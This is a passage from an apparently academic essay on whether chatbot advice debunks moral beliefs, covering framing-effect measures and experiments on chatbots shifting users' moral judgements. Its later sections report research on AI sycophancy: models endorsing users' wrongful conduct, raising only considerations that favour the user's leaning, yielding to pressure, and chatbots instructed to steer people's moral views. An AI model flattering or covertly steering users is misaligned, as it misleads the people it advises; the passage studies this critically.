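Demaree-Cotton also describes how an irrelevant factor might determine which relevant facts you notice. For example, anger might make you more alert to a victim's suffering. This seems less harmless than she suggests. An angry reader might notice only the suffering and a cheerful one only the excuses, so each would be reasoning from only part of the evidence. A chatbot could mislead the woman in the same way by listing true and relevant points that all favoured her.

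### Four questions about an influence

These cases suggest four questions to ask about anything that influences moral beliefs:

1. Does it change the belief?
2. Would a morally irrelevant change have reversed its push?
3. Do reasons still do some of the work?
4. Is there independent evidence that the factor goes with moral truth?

The first question is whether the belief changes, because the causal premise depends on it. People may consult an adviser whose verdict matches what they already thought, or repeat the verdict to an experimenter without believing it. In either case, the adviser's faults don't affect what they are justified in believing.

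The question about reversal is whether the influence would have supported the opposite belief just as strongly if something irrelevant had been different, as the mother's love would have if the babies had been swapped. It can be hard to describe the change correctly. Kumar and May give the example of someone who accepts affirmative action for black people but not for white people. That person may be responding to a history of mistreatment, which is relevant, even if they seem to be responding to skin colour, which is not.

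Marx differs from Alice, and the angry reader from the daydreamer, in the role that reasons play. An experimenter can investigate this role by making the reasons worse and seeing whether people become less convinced. If they stay just as convinced, something other than the reasons convinced them.

Even a factor that looks irrelevant may be a good guide to what is right. Kumar and May mention a child whose parent punishes her whenever she makes the parent angry. An act isn't wrong just because it makes somebody angry, but if this parent gets angry at lying, stealing and unfairness, the child will learn a good deal about morality. Evidence that a factor is a good guide has to be independent of the belief being examined. The woman can't show that her chatbot judges quarrels well by pointing out that it was right about hers.

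The debunking argument applies only if the belief changed. If it did, a reversible push is a strong reason to call the influence off-track, and the other two answers determine how much justification the belief retains.

### Demaree-Cotton's measure

Sinnott-Armstrong concluded from framing effects that moral intuitions have a large chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objected that he had never said how large, and she worked out a way to estimate it. She says a frame determines a person's belief if the person would have held an inconsistent belief if only the frame had been different.

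Suppose that 90% of people judge an act right when they read about it under frame A and only 20% do under frame B. The measure is the difference between these shares, 70%. For 100 people it implies the following pattern:

| Number of people | Verdict under frame A | Verdict under frame B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 70 | Right | Wrong |

So a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of holding a view that the other frame would have reversed. Demaree-Cotton thinks that chance is high enough to defeat the justification of such judgements.

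The chance of switching is 70% on average, but it differs between people. Of the 90 who say "right" under frame A, 70 (about 78%) would have switched, while none of the 10 who say "wrong" would have. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory seldom know which frame they have encountered. Someone who knows which way she was pushed, and whose verdict went that way, should use the higher figure.

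The actual effects are much smaller than in this example. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants read one version in which the two were strangers and another in which they were friends. When the strangers came first, 88% rated the lie between friends as worse. When the friends came first, 66% did. The order therefore determined about 22% of these judgements, and the rest would have stayed the same.

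Demaree-Cotton made the same calculation for all the suitable studies she knew of. On average, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same, though individual results ranged from 60% to 96%. This average leaves out cases where researchers found no significant effect. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a .45 chance of error as an example of one too high for justification. By comparison, Demaree-Cotton was inclined to think 80% good enough, though she admitted that she was unsure where to draw the line. She also expected framing to matter less for ordinary moral questions than for the strange dilemmas in these studies, since research outside ethics suggests that it has little effect on strongly held attitudes.

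But several frames may influence a judgement at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining it, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such frames combine.

### Why a reversible verdict is not the same as a wrong one

A 20% chance that the frame determined a belief doesn't mean a 20% chance that the belief is wrong, because someone who follows the frame will still be right under one of the two frames.

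Suppose that the act in the table is right, and that half of all people see each frame. Then 10 people in 100 are mistaken under frame A and 80 under frame B, so the average error rate is 45%. The 70 people whose judgment depends on the frame contribute 35 points of this, and the 10 who would call the act wrong under either frame contribute the other 10. If the act is wrong, the average error rate is 55%, and the frame again contributes 35 points.

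A frame therefore adds half as much error as the measure might suggest. Where it determines 20% of judgements, it accounts for errors in 10%, and it would have to determine 90% of them to produce Sinnott-Armstrong's .45 on its own. Demaree-Cotton was too hard on intuitions in this respect when she compared her figure with his, but she was too generous in another. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently wrong, so the 80% whose judgements would have stayed the same need not be right. Framing studies can therefore establish only a minimum error rate.

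The measure can also miss changes altogether. If *f* is the share of people who would judge the act right only under frame A, and *g* is the share who would judge it right only under frame B, then the difference between the two groups is *f* − *g*, but the share of people whose verdict depends on the frame is *f* + *g*. If half of each group judges the act right, the difference is zero, even though every person might have answered differently under the other frame. In the car experiment, up to 12% of people could have gone against the trend. At that maximum, 34% would have gone with it, and the order would have determined 46% of the judgements instead of 22%.

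Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody's opinion shifts against the overall trend. That may be reasonable when one wording makes an act sound worse, but it would be a mistake with a flatterer. If he tells each side in a quarrel that they were right, he pushes them in opposite directions, and the average opinion about who was to blame may not move.

### The meta-analysis and the studies of individuals

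A larger survey, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment compared a positive description of some options, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.50, which psychologists usually call medium. Cohen's *d*, the standard measure of such effects, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

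Publication bias probably explains some of this effect. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the literature, and many results were only just statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have added, the effect shrank to 0.22, which counts as small but is still clearly above zero.

Their averages hardly differ from Demaree-Cotton's, although they present their results as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggested. If opinion is evenly divided overall and answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% approval under one wording and 40% under the other, the same 20-point gap that she found. The corrected effect of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of about 9 points.

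The evidence is also narrow, despite the number of participants, because about 85% of the results from comparisons between groups came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a variant of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded that problem because participants say only which programme they favour. The problem's two wordings also may not be morally equivalent for everybody. Żuradzki argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that moral reasons may explain why people's answers shift between them.

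McDonald and colleagues have a better objection to the 80% figure. A difference between groups does not show how likely it is that a particular person would have changed her mind. Everybody might follow the frame a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might always follow it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under both frames for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgements, but not against moral judgement in general.

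In the main experiment of a more recent study, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and the same person's answers to the two cases differed in 62% of pairs. That is much higher than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, but it includes differences of a single point, and the average difference was only about one point out of a possible five. Some of the difference may also be noise, since people might answer differently if they met an identical case a week later. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, notes that researchers had rarely checked this.

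Participants then judged the cases again. They made their answers fully consistent in about half of the inconsistent pairs when they saw both cases on one screen, and in 38% when they saw them one at a time. So people do correct themselves, especially when the inconsistency is easy to see. Expertise seems to help less, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the effects were no smaller even among philosophers who specialized in the relevant issues. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel once, in her own words, is like the participants who saw one case at a time, except that she never sees the other case.

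### Changes in strength

An influence that doesn't change a person's verdict can still matter, because it may change how strongly they hold it. Andow illustrates this with two people who share two intuitions, that it is wrong to claim state benefits to which one has no legal right and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and only weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse, so they will probably design very different benefit systems.

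A measure that counts only reversed verdicts would miss a frame that changed how strongly people held a verdict without reversing it. Andow recalculated the results of a trolley study using participants' answers on a six-point scale. The order of the cases had large effects on four of the scenarios, with effect sizes between 0.74 and 0.95, though the study had only 25 people in each group. He suggests that philosophers could protect themselves by relying on the content of their intuitions and ignoring their strength, but doubts they could do this.

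Hardly anybody could do that in a real dispute. The woman may have thought from the start that she was probably in the right. If the chatbot raised her confidence from 60% to 95%, that may have determined whether she apologized, even though her verdict stayed the same.

### May's dilemma

May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, doubts that debunkers can find influences that are both large and clearly irrelevant. Framing is irrelevant, but he takes Demaree-Cotton's survey to show that it leaves the vast majority of moral beliefs unchanged. Disgust unconnected with the case is also irrelevant, and its effect is even smaller. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, pooled 50 studies in which researchers disgusted people before or while they made moral judgements. The average effect size was 0.11, and the effect disappeared after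 a correction for unpublished results. Evolution has had a large influence on what people value, but it works through morally relevant concerns such as fairness, reciprocity and the welfare of others.

Kumar and May explain why both requirements are hard to meet at once. Moral beliefs are varied and have many causes, some good and some bad. A cause general enough to affect them all, such as evolution, is unlikely to be defective in every case, while one that is always defective is unlikely to have much effect on so many different beliefs.

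In their 2019 reply to May, McDonald and colleagues disputed his estimates and argued that framing would cause trouble for moral judgements even if those estimates were right. The later meta-analysis gives little support to their criticism of the estimates, since its averages are close to May's figures. According to *Moral preference reversals* (2024), however, some moral judgements reverse completely when researchers change the task people use to express them.

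Their other argument is stronger. A small influence can change the verdict of anyone who is nearly undecided. Kumar and May play this down, arguing that framing reverses only unconfident judgements about tricky cases. But people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when a small influence from a biased adviser is most likely to change their minds.

May aimed his dilemma at arguments against large classes of moral belief. He and Kumar accept that narrower arguments can succeed, and they recommend those that target a pair of judgements. They cite a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges are not justified in treating similar applicants differently. This doesn't show that they were too harsh when hungry, since they may have been too lenient when full.

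An argument about the woman's quarrel is narrower still, because it concerns one belief of one person. A chatbot could be the main basis of that belief without having shaped her other moral beliefs, so the dilemma gives no general reason to expect such an argument to fail. It could still fail if the chatbot had little effect on her, or if good reasons convinced her.

There is no fixed size at which an influence becomes too large. McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable amount of unreliability depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and that moral mistakes can turn friends into enemies. A volunteer's mistake about a runaway trolley in an experiment does little harm, but if the woman wrongly believes she has nothing to apologize for, she may lose her friend. An unnecessary apology would do her very little harm, so even a modest chance that the chatbot misled her is a good reason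 to reconsider.

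## Whether chatbots change moral judgements, and whether by reasons or by say-so

Experimenters can test whether chatbots change moral judgements by giving similar people opposite advice and comparing what they then think. Nobody can rerun the woman's evening with a different answer, so we can't check in this way whether the chatbot helped lead her to believe she was innocent.

### The trolley experiments

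For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five in the trolley problem. They started a new conversation each time and varied only the wording. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it.

The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans online. Each person read one answer and then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. Some were told that ChatGPT had written the answer, and others that it came from a moral adviser. In both cases people's judgements tended to match the advice, and in the footbridge case the advice reversed the majority view. After reading ChatGPT's advice in favour, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% after its advice against.

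Demaree-Cotton's measure is the difference between the two shares. By that measure, the advice determined 38% of these judgements, compared with her average of about 20% for framing effects. The figure is higher for people who know which way the advice pushed them. If nobody reacts against the advice, 60% of those who approved after reading advice to push (38 of every 63) would have disapproved after reading the opposite advice. The two answers contradicted each other, so one was wrong. If half of all users had received each answer, following the advice would have led about 19 in every 100 users to a mistaken verdict.

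Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them were probably right, so this proves little by itself. But the researchers also used these replies to reconstruct how each group would have judged without advice. Participants had been randomly assigned the answer they read, so if they could accurately discount its influence, the reconstructed judgements would have been about the same in both groups. For ChatGPT's advice, the reconstructed judgements differed about as much as the actual ones did. People had come to regard the verdict as their own, which must happen for advice to become an intuition.

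The 38% is probably too high. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had set this rule in advance, but people who skimmed past the advice could not have followed it, and those who disagreed with it may have been more likely to misremember it. The experiment had no group that judged without advice, but in Greene's experiment 31% found the standard push acceptable without any, which suggests that the advice to push had more effect than the advice against.

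In May 2023 the same researchers repeated the footbridge case with 1,269 people who had passed the same kind of check. This time some read ChatGPT's whole answer and others only the sentence with its recommendation. The results first appeared in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, and then in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

| Date, supposed adviser and form of advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Difference |
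|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2022, moral adviser, with argument | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023, ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 2023, moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023, moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Including an argument made no significant difference to either adviser's influence. ChatGPT's advice had, if anything, a larger effect without the argument, so it is unlikely that the argument helped a great deal and chance hid the benefit. People rated advice with an argument as more plausible (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.29 for the recommendation alone), but they didn't follow it more often.

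Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT thought their adviser had less moral authority than people who thought it came from a moral adviser did, but they rated the same advice as more plausible. The researchers suspect rationalization, in which people follow advice to escape a painful choice and then judge it plausible to make up for the adviser's lack of authority. Alternatively, people may expect little of a chatbot and be more impressed when it gives a sensible answer.

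Later versions of ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and would not take sides. Other research suggests that the effect is not limited to such puzzles, on which few people have settled opinions, though it is not universal. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as an expert's did, including some decisions that were not about morality. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff had people decide, read advice and decide again. They changed their decisions much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and it again made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

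### Whether the change lasts

Participants in the trolley experiments gave their judgements minutes after reading the advice, and the effect may have faded within a day. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for a longer-lasting effect in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to follow deontological principles and another to follow utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

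The researchers scored the answers with a method that separates concern for consequences from the refusal to do harm. In ten "conflict" cases a harmful act produces the best outcome, so a utilitarian accepts the harm and a deontologist rejects it. In ten "agreement" cases the harm does too little good, so both reject it. Suppose that a person goes by consequences with probability *U*, and that whenever she does not, she rejects the harm as forbidden with probability *D*. The shares of harms she will reject are:

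- in agreement cases, *A* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- in conflict cases, *C* = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U* = *A* − *C*, so *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects nine harms out of ten in the agreement cases but only four out of ten in the conflict cases has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. She cares a lot about outcomes and is also strongly averse to doing harm, which a simple count of her utilitarian answers would not show.

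Each chatbot raised the score that matched its instructions and left the other roughly unchanged. On the scale that Lyu and colleagues used, people differed from the average by about one point. The deontological chatbot raised the average deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60. Two weeks later it was 0.37, so roughly three-quarters of the shift remained. The utilitarian chatbot raised the average utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60. Two weeks later it was 0.44, so roughly four-fifths of the shift remained.

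This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can shape judgements that people go on making without it. It is weaker evidence that they had internalized a moral principle, as the researchers believe, because the last test reused the same 20 dilemmas and some people may have remembered their earlier answers. About a fifth of the original recruits also dropped out. Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, but a second experiment, with 274 people, included a control group who judged alone. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67.

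Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed laws that the chatbots had not discussed, on matters such as abortion, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for any of these laws. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave the law as it is. But the estimate relies partly on a correlation between higher deontological scores and lower support for the proposals, and it does not establish that people who had talked to the deontological chatbot supported the laws less overall than people who had judged alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

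Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Their 53 participants, at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight such acts from 1 to 9 and talked with a chatbot for five minutes after first rating each one. In four of the conversations, the chatbot steered people towards a lower rating if they had given more than 5 and a higher one if they had given less. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. When the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for a more lenient one, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again, and the averages were 4.7 and 6.8.

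The chatbot always steered people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway. Someone whose bad mood makes her rate unusually harshly will probably give a milder rating next time. To allow for this regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues also looked at high and low ratings that people had given before the neutral chats. These barely changed during the session, so the immediate effect of the steering is probably real. By the follow-up two weeks later, however, the high ratings from the neutral rounds had fallen too. The researchers stress that the steered ratings held steady over those two weeks while the others drifted, but this drift also narrowed the difference between how far the two sets had moved. They tested the change during the session and the change after it, but did not compare the two sets over the whole period, so it is unclear how much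 of the chatbot's effect remained.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the steering. Their evidence is that participants liked both chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the steering, and people can like someone they know is trying to change their minds.

### Reasons and say-so

The steering chatbot gave no verdicts. It was instructed to ask questions and raise considerations, such as the damage an act might do or the pressure on the person who did it, without telling people to change their rating. So reasons can change people's judgements without a recommendation. The trolley follow-up showed that a recommendation given without reasons can also change them. Ordinary chatbots usually give both, as the woman's did when it cleared her and added that she had spoken out of concern.

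Landes and colleagues tried to find out whether advice changes people's moral judgements through its reasons or through the adviser's say-so, although people can respond to both at once. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. In one, somebody agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. On a 100-point scale, people who read advice favouring the selfish options gave judgements about 13 points more selfish than people who read advice favouring the altruistic ones. It made no difference whether they believed that the adviser was ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate, although they considered the philosopher more reliable.

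The second study was closer to ordinary use because its 490 participants used a working chatbot and gave their judgements both before and after its advice. The chatbot, AdviceAI, first answered some people's questions sensibly and other people's uselessly. For example, it recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance to someone who asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share. Everybody then read one of the sensible pieces of advice from the first study. People who had seen the useless answers trusted AdviceAI much less, but their judgements shifted just as much. The selfish advice shifted judgements by about 18 points in both groups. That figure may not be typical, since the study used only two dilemmas, chosen partly because the advice had worked in the first study.

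Perhaps these people assessed the reasons on their merits, as one should even when they come from a fool, or perhaps they deferred to any answer that looked sensible. The third study, with 663 people, set out to separate these explanations. AdviceAI now behaved sensibly throughout and always ended by recommending the selfish option. What varied was the support it gave:

- Good reasons: the same arguments as in the earlier studies.
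- No reasons: a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it equally long.
- Absurd reasons: for example, that laptops are known to become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved judgements about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved judgements about 7 points towards the altruistic option. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice seems good enough and move towards its verdict if they notice nothing wrong, and that the quality of the reasons makes little further difference. Even so, participants who had read good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them think again.

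The result for good reasons is uncertain. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without them. With about 220 people in each group, the data are compatible with good reasons making no difference or doubling the effect. The trolley follow-up makes a large benefit less likely, since adding an argument did not increase the effect. However, both experiments used short arguments by early models, and better arguments might have had a larger effect.

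A bare recommendation may also work through reasons that readers supply for themselves. For example, a reader told to sell a laptop for more money can see the appeal without an argument. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how far judgements would have drifted anyway. This uncertainty matters most for the backfiring, which the researchers had not predicted when they registered the study.

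If Landes and colleagues are right, a chatbot that told the woman only that she had done nothing wrong would have reassured her about as much. The actual chatbot's remarks about her concern and her friend's distress only had to sound sensible. It is harder to guess whether she would still have felt innocent a week later. Landes and colleagues expect effects like theirs to fade quickly, but the people in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, who had discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot, still showed the effect after two weeks. Say-so may be enough to change a judgement, with discussion needed to make the change last, but neither experiment tested this.

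### Why deference is not off-track in itself

Someone who defers to a good doctor about a rash will usually form a true belief, even if she can't follow the doctor's reasoning. Deference is therefore as reliable as the source. Let *k* be the share of people whose verdict depends on the advice, *r* the chance that the advice is right, and *s* the chance that these people would have been right on their own. Deference changes the overall share of correct verdicts by *k*(*r* − *s*).

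Demaree-Cotton's measure gives a value for *k*. Suppose it is 0.38, as in the first footbridge experiment, and that the people who follow the advice would have been right 60% of the time without it. An adviser who is right 90% of the time raises the share of correct verdicts by about 11 percentage points, and one who decides by coin toss lowers it by about 4. A large *k* means only that a great deal depends on how reliable the adviser is. In a framing study, the measure counts against people's judgements because everybody knows that a change of wording cannot affect what is right. Advice is different because a good adviser's verdict does depend on what is right.

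Many philosophers worry that deference holds back moral understanding, and some add that it is inauthentic. These worries don't support a debunking argument, because a person could stop growing morally and still have only true beliefs.

Landes and colleagues make another objection that does concern truth. They consider it especially inappropriate to defer to language models because these generate text from statistical patterns in language and have no commitment to getting things right. But a thermometer has no such commitment either, and people rely on it because its reading changes with the temperature. They could likewise rely on a chatbot's verdicts if those changed with the morally relevant facts, and models can be trained to do this, at least to some extent. Whether a belief formed by deference is off-track thus depends on what shapes the model's verdict.

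The second study by Landes and colleagues reveals something wrong with how people defer. Participants who had just watched a chatbot recommend interpretive dance had good reason to discount its next answer, yet that answer moved them as much as it moved other participants. The answer looked sensible, so perhaps they were right to consider it afresh. But if they moved because the chatbot had endorsed an option, they were ignoring an undermining defeater. Few philosophers would call a belief held in this way justified, even if it happened to be true.

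### Whether something that can persuade people of either side can track the truth

One quick argument would make it unnecessary to examine models' verdicts. Copies of a single model made some people more deontological and others more utilitarian, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. According to this argument, a process that can lead people to either of two incompatible views does not respond to which of them is true.

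People can learn from someone who is able to argue persuasively for either side of a question. A good barrister can do this, and a good philosophy teacher can convince a class of a view in the morning and refute it in the afternoon. Whether persuasion leads people to true beliefs depends on what determined which side the persuader argued for.

The researchers in these experiments determined which advice participants received. They assigned it at random for most participants, while in Teng and colleagues' study the person's own first rating decided whether the chatbot would press for strictness or leniency. Neither the random assignment nor the first rating has any bearing on whether the act was wrong. To the extent that participants changed their minds because of such advice, their new judgements are as easy to debunk as judgements made by tossing a coin. This holds even for those whom Teng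 and colleagues' chatbot moved with relevant considerations, because it raised only the ones that favoured its side. These conclusions do not automatically apply to a chatbot that nobody has instructed to take a side.

The comparison with barristers is limited because a jury hears both of them, which gives the better case an advantage as long as jurors weigh the reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually hears only one answer. If she also accepts whatever seems good enough, she will catch an absurd answer but not a plausible wrong one. The quick argument therefore fails, but the evidence behind it shows that users correct few of a model's mistakes. So if their new beliefs track the truth, it is mostly because the model's verdict did.

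### What sways the model's own verdict

Plainly irrelevant text can influence models' moral verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages, such as a description of a picnic or of a foul smell, before unrelated moral questions. The unpleasant passages generally made models less likely to choose the action that respects a moral rule. The largest drop, over 30 percentage points, was in a small Llama model on questions with a clear right answer. But neutral and pleasant passages also disrupted that model's answers, and no model did much more than 10 points worse after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, was mostly unaffected when it judged other people's conduct. The chatbots that most people consult are more like GPT-4.1 than the small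 models, so the study gives only slight grounds for distrusting those chatbots.

Other influences are harder to classify. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Anyone who deferred to both versions would have changed their mind because OpenAI had released an update. The paper raises several possible causes: the training text may have contained a different mix of moral views, developers may have introduced their own, or it may be easier for more logical models to add up lives than to respect rights. Users were right to follow the newer version if it reasoned better, but not if it neglected rights because they are hard to quantify. The change in its verdicts looks the same in both cases.

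The woman has a similar problem, because she doesn't know whether the chatbot weighed what she had told it or would have cleared anybody. To test this, she could describe the quarrel again and add that her friend had begged her to keep the divorce secret. If the chatbot still replied that she had done nothing wrong, she would have good reason to discount its first reply.

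## Sycophancy

Researchers have to compare many of a chatbot's replies to find out whether it is sycophantic. A single reply can't show whether the chatbot took the woman's story into account or would have cleared anyone of wrongdoing.

### Agreement, politeness and flattery

Sycophancy differs from politeness, since a chatbot can tell someone gently that she was wrong or curtly that she was right. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the chatbot's verdict and its style, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The verdict had a large effect on how right people thought they were, and the style had no significant effect.

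Sycophancy is harder to separate from a proper response to what the user has said. A user's opinion is some evidence, and a sensible adviser takes it into account. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by varying who holds the opinion. The researchers gave models questions with no certain answer, including whether an action in a short story was moral, added a relevant fact, and asked for a probability. One version of the question mentioned no one's opinion, another said that a named third person held a certain view, and another said that the user held it. They count as sycophancy only the extra shift in probability when the view is the user's.

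That extra movement varied widely between models. From a starting point of 50%, GPT-4o-mini's average shifts would take it to 58% when the third person held the view and to just under 60% when the user did, so about four-fifths of its apparent sycophancy was a response to anyone's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved about two points further for the user. The third person's view did not move the smallest model tested, a version of Llama, but the user's would have taken it from 50% to 76%. These averages combine the moral questions with forecasts of how conversations would end and judgements of what various cultures accept.

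A third person is an imperfect comparison in a quarrel. The woman was there, so she knows more than a bystander, but she also has a motive to tell the story in her own favor, and a good adviser would allow for both.

Atwell and colleagues also checked the models' answers against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They applied it to each model's own estimates, so they did not need to know the right answer to a moral question. Deferring to the user generally made a model's error worse if it was already overreacting to the new fact, but usually brought it closer to the figure Bayes' rule gives if it was underreacting.

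### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The study also included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. Readers had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

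The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three gaps. If so, it is a difference of 49 percentage points, which is much larger than a 49% increase. But the rates for the open-ended requests and the harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,432 of the harmful statements, so models approved of a smaller share of all the harmful statements than the reported rate of nearly half.

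The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o commended the poster's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park did not provide bins.

A vote on Reddit doesn't establish what is right, because the voters may share the prejudices of an unusual group and they hear only one side. Cheng and colleagues partly address the worry about prejudice by showing that their result holds when they use judgements from paid online workers instead. Hearing only one side matters less when comparing the models with the voters, since both read the same posts.

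The choice of posts is a more serious problem. Because Reddit's readers had condemned every poster, a model could disagree with those readers only by being more lenient. A model with no bias towards users, but with somewhat different moral views from Reddit's, would also have endorsed some of these posters. To tell favouritism from disagreement, researchers need to know how often the same models condemn posters whom Reddit cleared. The open-ended requests are better evidence of favouritism, because nobody had selected them for a harsh human verdict and the models were still far more approving than people.

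Researchers can also detect favouritism without any standard of right and wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The messages differed only in which choice the user leaned towards. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. On average, 54 other models were about as one-sided. Some of this is reasonable, because a person who leans towards paying little for coffee has revealed something about her tastes, but a leaning towards sending a stranger little is at best weak evidence of what she owes the stranger.

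*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models yield more readily to pressure when it favours the better answer. Nine models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options, with and without a note claiming that experts, or most people, favoured one option. On factual questions, strongly worded notes made the models abandon wrong answers 40% of the time and right answers 32% of the time. On moral questions, the models abandoned worse and better answers at the same rate, 37%, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised both moral rates to about 51%.

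That result is weaker than it sounds. With no note at all, the models got 50.3% of the moral questions right, no better than guessing, and a model that can't tell which answer is right can't resist only the misleading notes. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. Since it can give sensible advice about everyday dilemmas, something about the questions or their two-option format may have hidden its ability. The notes also cited experts and majorities rather than the user, so they tested conformity in general. More usefully, Kim and Flanigan found that in about four-fifths of the moral cases they examined where a model had followed a misleading note, the note had affected the argument as well as the conclusion. A model's reasons may therefore be a product of the pressure on it, even when they read like an independent assessment.

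### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in one of four conflicts, without knowing about that judgment. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit users. One experiment also varied the style of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. The third was the live chat about a conflict from the participant's own life. The table gives the differences, on scales from 1 to 7, between participants who received endorsement and those who received disapproval.

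| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

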